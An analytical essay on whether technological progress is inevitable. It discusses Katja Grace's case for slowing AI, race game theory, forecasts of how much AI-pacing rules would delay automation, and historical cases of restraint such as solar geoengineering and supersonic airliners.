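Much of the argument over inevitability in AI safety goes back to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, December 2022), written when far less money depended on AI. Grace set out to explain why people who feared extinction from AI had given so little thought to slowing it down. She had no strong view on whether anyone should do so, but thought the usual reasons for dismissing the idea were poor.

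One of her replies concerns the premise that someone would gain. People do not build machines that are useless to them, and an AI that would probably kill its makers is worse than useless. If developers understood this, she argues, no deep economic force would push them to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because the glory would come before the harm. Her reply shifts the dispute from whether economic forces are irresistible to whether developers can recognise the danger in time.

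Grace also denies that economic value makes a technology unstoppable. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial disease was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year.

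She says the list is a set of quick guesses. She does not estimate how much later each technology arrived than it otherwise would have, and she wonders whether some of the weapons on the list are just not very useful. It refutes the claim that people pursue every valuable technology as fast as they can, but it cannot show how often deliberate restraint causes a long delay.

She replies to the premise that no one can stop everyone by arguing that coordination doesn't require a world government. Stigma can keep people out of a field, and countries can pass similar laws because they have similar worries. She adds that if China is all that keeps the United States from regulating AI, China is in an excellent position, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree. Trump's rejection of cooperation with China on AI safety in October 2026 suggests that the United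 States might not agree, but that reflects one government's policy, which could change.

Grace also suspects a habit of thought in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". People with this habit treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, and call a rule worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She offers this as a weak guess that may be unfair to those she disagrees with. Still, it accurately describes the mistake of inferring that because a technology will arrive eventually, regulation cannot change when it arrives.

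### The race as a two-player game

The most serious argument for the premise that no one can stop everyone is that rivals have an incentive to race even when all of them would prefer that nobody did. A simple game shows when this is true. Two developers each choose to restrain themselves or race. If both restrain, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A developer who restrains while the other races gets 0. The incentive to race then depends on how much a developer gets by racing while the other restrains.

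| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning alone is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

If winning alone is worth 4, each developer does better by racing whatever the rival does. Racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because even a developer who is certain that the rival will hold back does better by racing.

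An outside authority could solve it by imposing a penalty on racing worth more than 1, which would make restraint the better choice in both columns. Repeating the game can also help. Suppose both developers hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. Racing gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later one (1 instead of 3), so restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. This only works if each developer can see what the other is doing and no single round settles the contest. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent control would say the last condition fails for AI.

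If winning alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a developer in a hurry may lose control of the system, the best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 50 per cent. For example, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7 when *p* is 70 per cent, but restraint is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3 when it is 30 per cent.

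Grace reaches a similar conclusion by explicitly including the danger in the game. In her version, building costs 1 and a developer who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose 10 in a catastrophe. At a 50 per cent chance, each developer does best by copying the other. Her other numbers imply that, whatever the other developer does, building is better if the chance is below 45 per cent and worse if it is above 90 per cent.

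She stresses that the numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. The upper one stays at 90 per cent, because a developer who expects the rival to build faces the same catastrophe whether or not it builds too. So racing can look rational even to people who think the technology is terribly dangerous, if they believe others will certainly build it.

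In a more elaborate model, Grace assumes that one developer's safety work can also benefit its rival. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of the careful developer's safety work also benefits the rival. The careful developer does best by going as slowly as possible and working on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and Grace claims only that racing is far from obviously the right response to a race.

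### How a belief in inevitability can come true

In the version of the game where winning alone is worth 2, believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. Suppose each developer thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Both then race, and each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right. If each had put the chance at 60 per cent, both would have held back and also concluded that they were right, even though the technology and payoffs were the same. Anyone who persuades the developers that a race is coming can therefore help to cause it, and the race that follows is not evidence that it was inevitable.

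When winning alone is worth 4, however, both developers race whatever each expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement about AI races is therefore about whether winning alone would be better than mutual restraint. Developers act on what they believe about this, and they could be wrong.

Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who pointed out that influential people's belief in determinism has consequences even if determinism is false. The same essay recalls the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. The letter warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The United States eventually built the bomb to beat Germany to it. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what the physicists knew, but Germany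 never mounted a sustained effort, so the United States was the only serious competitor in the race.

### How much delay would a rule cause?

Futility is a matter of degree, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much delay would result from Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tested the proposal in its simulation of how AI will automate its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same simulation and found that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months.

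Delaying one training run does much less. Lifland estimates that holding back a single pretraining run (the long first stage of building a model) by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the time held back, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Limiting how companies use their computing power would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a rule against using more than 15 per cent of it to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that might follow once AI does its own research.

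| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model is used in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
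| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waiting period achieves so little because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. By contrast, a cap on computing power takes away something researchers need every day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean favour combining the two if politics allows, since the cap would slow progress immediately and the waiting period would have more of its effect later.

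All these figures depend on strong assumptions. Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might well have less effect. The medians come from wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

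The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simulation's three stages as they stood a year earlier. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improves itself. The forecasters date the first stage by extrapolating the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, and adjust for the growth of computing power and for AI's own help with research. Only some of the settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The 2025 version left out the automation of chip design and production, and assumed that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

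Forecasters also disagree about when these milestones would arrive without any rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it. In November they moved their forecasts to earlier dates, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's help. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had put the median for nearly complete automation in late 2032, using deliberately conservative assumptions. The gap between these forecasts is about thirty times as long as the delay from the waiting period. The estimated delay is still meaningful because each estimate of it compares two runs of the same model, with and without the rule, so an error in the starting date partly cancels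 out. An error about how much AI speeds up research would not cancel, because the waiting period delays progress only by making researchers use slightly older AI.

Limits on computing power look even more effective if better software cannot sustain accelerating progress without more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this assumption and finds that halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, so progress that would have taken four years takes eight. The assumption is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

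Whether a two-month delay is futile depends on what people could do in that time. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not provide nearly that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, but he still calls the proposal helpful and recommends a longer wait. Two months might be enough to test a model properly or fix a known security flaw, but probably not to solve a research problem that has resisted a decade of work. Critics may well be right that the wait is too short to make AI safe. But the estimated delays range from a few days to about a year, depending on the rule, so they give little support to the claim that no rule could change when AI arrives.

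## What counts as holding a technology back

Simulations can only estimate how much a rule might delay AI, but history shows what rules and objections have done to other technologies. Using that history requires distinguishing restraint from ordinary failure. Many inventions disappeared because they were expensive or worked badly, and those cases are not evidence that a society can turn down a technology it wants.

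Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that someone had the means and a motive to pursue. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts only decisions to hold back "indefinitely". That would exclude a twenty-year pause, so he treats delay separately.

Delay means that a technology arrives later than it would have without the restraint. Redirection means that development continues in a different form or for different uses because a rule or norm has closed off others. Maas notes, for example, that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era, but civilians still seed clouds to make rain. Abandonment means that developers give up something they had started or seriously planned, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with radiological weapons known as "death dust". Prohibition is a legal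 ban, which may lead to any of these outcomes, or to none if nobody was going to do what it forbids.

### Four tests and a scorecard

A case counts against inevitability only if the technology was feasible, someone able to build it had a strong incentive to do so, a rule or concern about harm stopped them, and the restraint lasted.

The cause is usually the hardest to establish, because rules often work by raising costs. Suppose a project would earn $10 billion and cost $8 billion, and safety rules add $4 billion. The investors drop it because of cost, but the rules are what stopped it, since it would have made $2 billion without them. If the project would have cost $11 billion even without the rules, it would have lost money anyway, so the rules didn't stop it, even if many people protested against it.

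How long restraint has to last depends on which inevitability claim it is meant to refute. A twenty-year delay is enough to refute the claim that restraint can't change when a technology arrives. The claim that the technology will arrive eventually is consistent with a delay of any length.

The scorecard below adds three questions to the four tests. They ask how hard the restraint was to maintain, which affects how much we can learn about AI from a case.

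| Heading | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | How much could someone able to build it expect to gain? | Turning down something of little value is easy |
| Feasibility | Could they have built it at the time? | Nobody can restrain what cannot work |
| Cause | Would they have gone ahead if nobody had objected or made a rule? | Separates restraint from commercial failure |
| Substitutes | Could they get the same benefit another way? | A good alternative makes restraint cheap |
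| Verification | Could others tell whether anyone was cheating? | Undetected cheating can make restraint look successful |
| Duration | How long did the restraint last? | Shows how much time it gained |
| Leakage | How much of the activity moved to other firms, countries or hidden sites? | Displacement can cancel the effect |

### Two collections of cases

The larger collection is a survey by Maas, who has said it contains "about 160 candidate cases", many of which need much more analysis. He sorts them by whether the developer decided alone, coordinated with others or had the restraint imposed from outside. He also rates how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to AI, and acknowledges that the strength ratings are subjective.

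The examples in the Verfassungsblog essay vary widely. Edward Teller designed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States abandoned a project that had put nearly half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began.

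Some of the delays he lists would fail the tests above. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity, so nobody could have decided against it. Neural networks may have lost decades because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach to AI, again without any decision to hold them back. In a stranger case, investors avoided mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

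Maas recognises that motives are difficult to untangle. Some governments thought a technology would not work or would duplicate what they had, while others dropped it because of infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He finds that worries about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases. He still concludes that governments have shown more restraint than rational self-interest would predict. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of his estimates of what each government stood to gain, and nobody has yet worked out those gains for most of the 160 candidates.

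AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a narrower definition and far fewer cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". This definition excludes a company that cancels a product for fear of bankruptcy. It would also exclude a developer who stopped building AI for fear of being killed by it, so the cases provide little evidence about Katja Grace's argument that self-interest could be enough reason to hold back.

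The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, then pick a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they had investigated by October 2023: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also has a longer list of plausible cases they had not examined, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

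AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the value at stake in the three cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but says it is unclear who could have captured it. The real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, which the post calls the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

### Solar geoengineering

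Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release particles, or gases that form particles, in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) reports that the eruption cooled the planet's surface by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the following year.

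The incentive for any single country to use the method is small compared with the global benefits. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates that the method would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. He puts the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year, at most 1 per cent of the global figure. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and he thinks an oil company would gain little after allowing for the backlash.

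These estimates also assume that the method works without doing great harm. Heninger considers its risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Poulin's list of possible harms includes drought in Africa and Asia, damage to the ozone layer and "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if people suddenly stopped using the method after decades.

It remains uncertain whether the method is feasible. Some of the estimates Poulin collects allow two decades to build the necessary infrastructure, while other researchers think existing aircraft could start sooner at lower altitudes. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that six decades after the first papers, nobody knows whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Restraint is part of the reason for this uncertainty. AI Impacts points out that opponents who object that nobody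 has shown the method to be safe also oppose the experiments that could show it. A technology can therefore look unfeasible because people held it back.

Scientists did much to hold geoengineering back. AI Impacts describes a taboo on publishing about it, which the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke in 2006. Researchers had been publishing one or two papers a year, which rose to more than fifty by 2009. Outdoor experiments remained rare. Heninger says that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes governments reluctant to fund it, and that environmental groups campaign against individual tests.

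The tests are small. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* gives the example of releasing about a kilogram of aerosol, far less than an aeroplane emits on one flight. Harvard's SCoPEx project, which began in 2015, planned to release chalk-like particles from a balloon and measure how they spread. Poulin reports that the team gave up a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups organised against it. The researchers suspended the project in 2023 and dropped it in 2024. Shaw and Stock announced the decision for Harvard in *An Update on SCoPEx* without giving a reason.

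Other cancellations had more mixed causes. A British test, SPICE, ended in 2012 amid a dispute over patents, according to references in New Consensus' *Past SAI experiments*. In 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. City officials decided that the site permit did not cover the work, according to SRM360's *UW Marine Cloud Brightening*. The city council, which had not known about the project until The New York Times reported it, then voted unanimously to stop it. The cancellations are fairly good evidence that opposition delayed research, but they don't show that anyone has stopped a country that wanted to cool the planet. AI Impacts offers a simpler reason why no country has tried: the method would work within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great,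 so governments can wait.

By 2026 the restraint was weakening. More than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October for a summit on deliberately intervening in the climate (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A former United Nations official said that American and European policymakers were privately considering solar geoengineering (Hiar, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, 2026). A former Trump adviser argued to Republicans in July that it could temporarily prolong the use of fossil fuels, which may be part of its appeal (Hiar, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*, 2026).

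Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling and lists five outdoor experiments among the projects it funds. Only one involves particles meant for the stratosphere. In that experiment, according to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a balloon will carry tiny amounts of mineral dust up in a box and bring them back without releasing them. The design suggests that the old norm still limits what a funder will pay for.

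Private companies are less constrained. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell its technology to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The public learned about some of its low-altitude outdoor tests only when Politico reported on a pitch to investors. Stardust calls them equipment checks that used materials such as air-show smoke, and it reportedly has no current plans for more outdoor tests (SRM360, *Stardust*). Small tests are evidently easy to hide, but a programme large enough to cool the planet would be much harder to conceal because it would need regular flights into the stratosphere.

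The American company Make Sunsets provides a clear case of displacement. It launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, then moved to Nevada and California after Mexico announced that it would ban the practice. But it told American regulators in 2025 that it had released only about 0.1 tons of the gas, far too little to affect the climate. Larger operators seem unlikely to act alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players probably could not take control of the Earth's temperature.

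Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned geoengineering, and legislators in 29 states introduced 70 more ban bills in the latest session, of which one passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The federation opposes the bans and blames them on the false belief that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. Florida has called its ban a success, although nobody was doing geoengineering there when it passed. The ban could matter if a company later wanted to operate in Florida, but it has not held anyone back so far.

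| Heading | Solar geoengineering | Evidence against inevitability |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Trillions of dollars worldwide, perhaps $10 billion a year for a large country | Moderate |
| Feasibility | Plausible, but largely untested | Weak |
| Cause | Scientific norms and local opposition | Fairly strong for research, weak for deployment |
| Substitutes | Cutting emissions, which costs more; flood defences for cities | Moderate |
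| Verification | Hard for small tests, easier for planetary cooling | Moderate |
| Duration | About 50 years since the first proposal AI Impacts counts, with a weaker taboo since 2006 | Moderate |
| Leakage | One company moved country, at a tiny scale | Fairly strong so far |

### Forgotten technologies and relabelled failures

The historical record probably omits many cases of restraint. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that collapsed, but a weapon that nobody built gets a brief mention at most. Maas's survey can include only cases that left public records. He also describes how people tend to explain those cases away by assuming that a government gave up a technology only because it knew the technology would never work. If people explain every case this way, no evidence can disprove the claim that technological development is inevitable.

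The opposite mistake is to count a commercial failure as restraint. Maas's most disputed example is the early electric car. He says electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The obvious objection is that batteries were poor. By one estimate, the energy they store for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so an electric car of 1910 was at a severe disadvantage on long journeys.

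Defenders of the cultural explanation reply that engineering and taste affected each other. Electric cars made shorter trips and did not need cranking by hand, which helped give them a feminine image. If more people had bought them anyway, manufacturers would have had more reason to improve the batteries. This is possible, but it requires a long chain of effects, whereas limited range would have put off many buyers directly. Researchers could test the cultural explanation by looking at city deliveries and taxis, where range and image mattered less. If electric vehicles also lost there, something other than masculinity was probably responsible.

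Even if the cultural explanation is right, the electric car is a poor example of restraint. Buyers preferred another product, and nobody held the technology back out of concern about harm. *Counterfactual history and the history of technology*, published in Technology's Stories, distinguishes counterfactuals that test causes from "paths not taken", which historians use to criticise a society's choices. A historian can imagine a century of electric cars, and perhaps regret that it didn't happen, without showing that anyone chose to hold the technology back.

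Neither collection can show how common restraint is, because both began with a search for examples of it, and nobody has a list of all the technologies that people badly wanted and could have built. Suppose half of Maas's 160 candidates are genuine. Those 80 cases would be 20 per cent of the total if there were 400 such technologies, but 1 per cent if there were 8,000.

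## Civil supersonic flight

Supersonic airliners have flown, whereas nobody yet knows whether solar geoengineering would work. Two models carried paying passengers in the 1970s, and no airline has operated one since 2003. Some people attribute their disappearance to public objections to the noise and the laws that followed, while others think supersonic travel was always too expensive.

### The race to build one

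By the early 1960s, jets had cut the Atlantic crossing to about seven hours, and much of the industry expected the next generation of airliners to fly faster than sound. Boeing put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that airlines could load cargo through the nose, partly because it expected passengers to move to supersonic aircraft and leave the 747 to carry freight.

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. President John F. Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, just after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde. The government would pay most of the cost of developing Boeing's 2707, a larger aircraft meant to fly at 2.7 times the speed of sound.

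In 1969 President Richard Nixon said that supersonic transports were coming anyway, and that the only question was whether people would fly in American ones or another country's. He was combining an inevitability argument, that American restraint would not stop the technology, with a jeopardy argument, that restraint would end the country's lead in aircraft manufacturing. Official forecasts seemed to support him, with airlines expected to buy about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990 even if the aircraft could exceed the speed of sound only over water.

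### The Oklahoma City tests

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge and reach the ground as a thunderlike boom. The boom occurs all along the aircraft's supersonic route, not only when it passes the speed of sound. To find out how much of this noise people would tolerate, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964.

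Residents made 655 complaints in the first week, even though the city had reasons to be sympathetic. Slate (2014) reports that one in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing and that the Chamber of Commerce held a celebratory dinner. However, the FAA had not asked the city's elected officials for permission.

The jets produced 1,253 booms, about eight a day. According to AvGeekery, an aviation website, some construction workers began to time their lunch by the noon boom, and 147 windows broke in two of the city's tallest buildings. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* reports 9,594 complaints about damage. The FAA paid only 229 of the people who complained, an average of $56 each.

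Interviewers from the University of Chicago surveyed residents during the tests. About 73 per cent thought they could live with the booms and 25 per cent thought they could not. That minority would have been very large on a national scale. A boom reaches the ground in a strip about 50 miles wide, so a 2,500-mile route across the country would expose about 125,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States in 1970, about 8.5 million people lived in an area that size. If a quarter of them could not live with the booms, a single route would have been intolerable to about two million people.

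### Congress and the overland ban

The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and national environmental groups later joined the campaign. They objected to the booms, noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Opposition also extended beyond environmentalists. Senator William Proxmire attacked the subsidy, and the physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a review of the programme for the Nixon administration, testified against it. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith also opposed the programme.

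In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 215 to 204 to end funding, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. Six representatives or three senators could have reversed the result in their chamber by changing sides. Supporters tried to revive the programme in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37. Boeing did not continue at its own expense, which suggests it did not expect the aircraft to repay the full cost of development.

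The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to the public backlash against the agency's test flights and states that its purpose was to protect people from booms, not to prohibit speed as such. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom at the time, and nobody could reliably monitor or control one, so the FAA banned any civil flight above Mach 1 without special permission.

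### What happened to Concorde and the Tu-144

Foreign governments went ahead, as Nixon had predicted. The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968 and Concorde two months later. By then sixteen airlines held options on 74 Concordes, but these were not firm orders. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, and most of the other airlines followed.

Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, but only 14 entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. Regular flights began in January 1976 from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Flights to Washington started that May, but New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until the courts intervened in 1977. The North Atlantic became the main market. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) notes that Concorde halved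 the journey time between New York and London.

Other governments also restricted where Concorde could fly at supersonic speed. Malaysia withdrew permission for supersonic flights in 1977 after three return trips between London and Singapore. The route resumed in January 1979 and closed in November 1980. Within the United States, Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas from 1979 to 1980, but had to stay below the speed of sound, so its passengers saved hardly any time.

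A Concorde crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people and grounded the fleet for more than a year. Concorde returned to service during the slump in air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Air France and British Airways retired it in 2003.

The Tu-144 did much worse. The Soviet Union built 16, one of which crashed at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing 14 people. The Soviet airline Aeroflot first used the plane to carry mail and freight between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, and added passengers in November 1977. It operated only 55 passenger flights before ending the service in June 1978, shortly after another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight.

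### Was it the ban or the cost?

The best reason to blame the ban is that it closed the world's largest domestic air market to supersonic flight. Concorde also could not cross the Pacific without refuelling, so it had few routes where many people would pay to travel faster. Losing a large market can end a project even if other routes remain open, because the manufacturer has to recover the cost of development. Suppose a new airliner costs $15 billion to develop and the manufacturer earns $75 million on each one, so it has to sell 200 to break even. If ocean routes need 120 aircraft and overland routes another 150, the ban turns a profitable project into a loss.

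The ban may have made this worse by restricting speed instead of noise. A manufacturer that designed a much quieter supersonic airliner would still have been unable to sell it for American overland routes. The FAA considered noise standards for future supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed limits in 1990, but withdrew them in 1994. Those limits concerned takeoff and landing, so manufacturers had no sonic boom level to design for.

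There is also a lot of evidence that cost alone would have made Concorde fail. It flew about 17 passenger-miles on an imperial gallon of fuel, against about 46 for an early 747, so it used 2.7 times as much fuel per passenger-mile. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. A return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000 in 1997, some 30 times the cheapest fare. Compared with the cheapest fare, passengers paid about $1,100 extra for each of the seven hours they saved. The difference from a first-class fare was much smaller, but few people flew first class.

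Concorde was expensive to maintain because the fleet had only 14 aircraft, which were old and used specialised engines and parts. Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for supporting them, decided in 2003 to end that support. British Airways had often earned an annual operating profit on Concorde, but only because the British and French governments had written off more than £1 billion in development costs.

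The order of events also supports the cost explanation. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options two months before the FAA adopted the ban and nine months before the oil shock. Pan Am complained of Concorde's short range, small payload and high operating costs compared with the new wide-bodied jets. This evidence is not conclusive, because the airlines already knew that a ban was likely. The official forecast is stronger evidence, because it had allowed for a ban on overland booms and still predicted 500 sales. The ban therefore cannot explain why airlines flew only 14 Concordes.

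The Tu-144 was close to a test of supersonic travel without a ban. It flew about 2,000 miles over land, for a state airline that did not need to make a profit, in a country where residents could not easily complain. It still failed within months. But it was unreliable and burned a lot of fuel, so its failure is weak evidence of how a better design would have done.

Cost therefore explains Concorde's failure better than the ban does. The ban is a more plausible explanation for the lack of a successor, but only a partial one, because supersonic flight over the oceans remained legal and no company built a new airliner for those routes.

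### The return of supersonic flight

President Trump signed an executive order on 6 June 2025 telling the FAA to repeal the overland ban. The FAA published a proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). A bill on the same subject, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, was still before Congress that August, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026). Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reports that the House had already passed it.

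The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. An aircraft could fly at any speed as long as its boom raised air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, nearly twenty times as much. Aerospace America notes that the limit applies to pressure, not to how annoying people find the sound. The FAA chose it because researchers still lack the data to determine how much boom people will tolerate, the same difficulty the agency had in 1973.

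The FAA expects the first operators to comply by using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising altitude. A shock wave heading downwards therefore bends back up, and it does so before reaching the ground if the aircraft is not flying too fast. The Colorado company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025 with its small XB-1 test aircraft.

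Mach cutoff limits an aircraft's speed. In still air, the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 760 miles per hour on a mild day. Sound travels at about 660 miles per hour at cruising altitude, so the limit there is roughly Mach 1.15. The table compares cruising times for a 2,500-mile journey at three speeds.

| Aircraft | Speed at altitude | Time for 2,500 miles | Time saved |
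|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jet at Mach 0.85 | 560 mph | 4 hours 28 minutes | None |
| Supersonic aircraft using Mach cutoff, Mach 1.15 | 760 mph | 3 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| Supersonic aircraft at Mach 1.7 | 1,120 mph | 2 hours 14 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

An airline using Mach cutoff would save only about half as much time as one flying at Mach 1.7, and the safe speed would vary with the weather. The FAA would still prohibit the higher speeds needed to save the rest of that time unless the aircraft itself was quiet enough.

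NASA is working on such a design, the experimental X-59, whose long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). NASA plans to study how communities react to the sound, as the FAA did in Oklahoma City, but with a much quieter aircraft. The FAA would not yet allow a quiet boom above its 0.11-pound limit, and it says more research is needed before manufacturers can use the X-59's technology in airliners.

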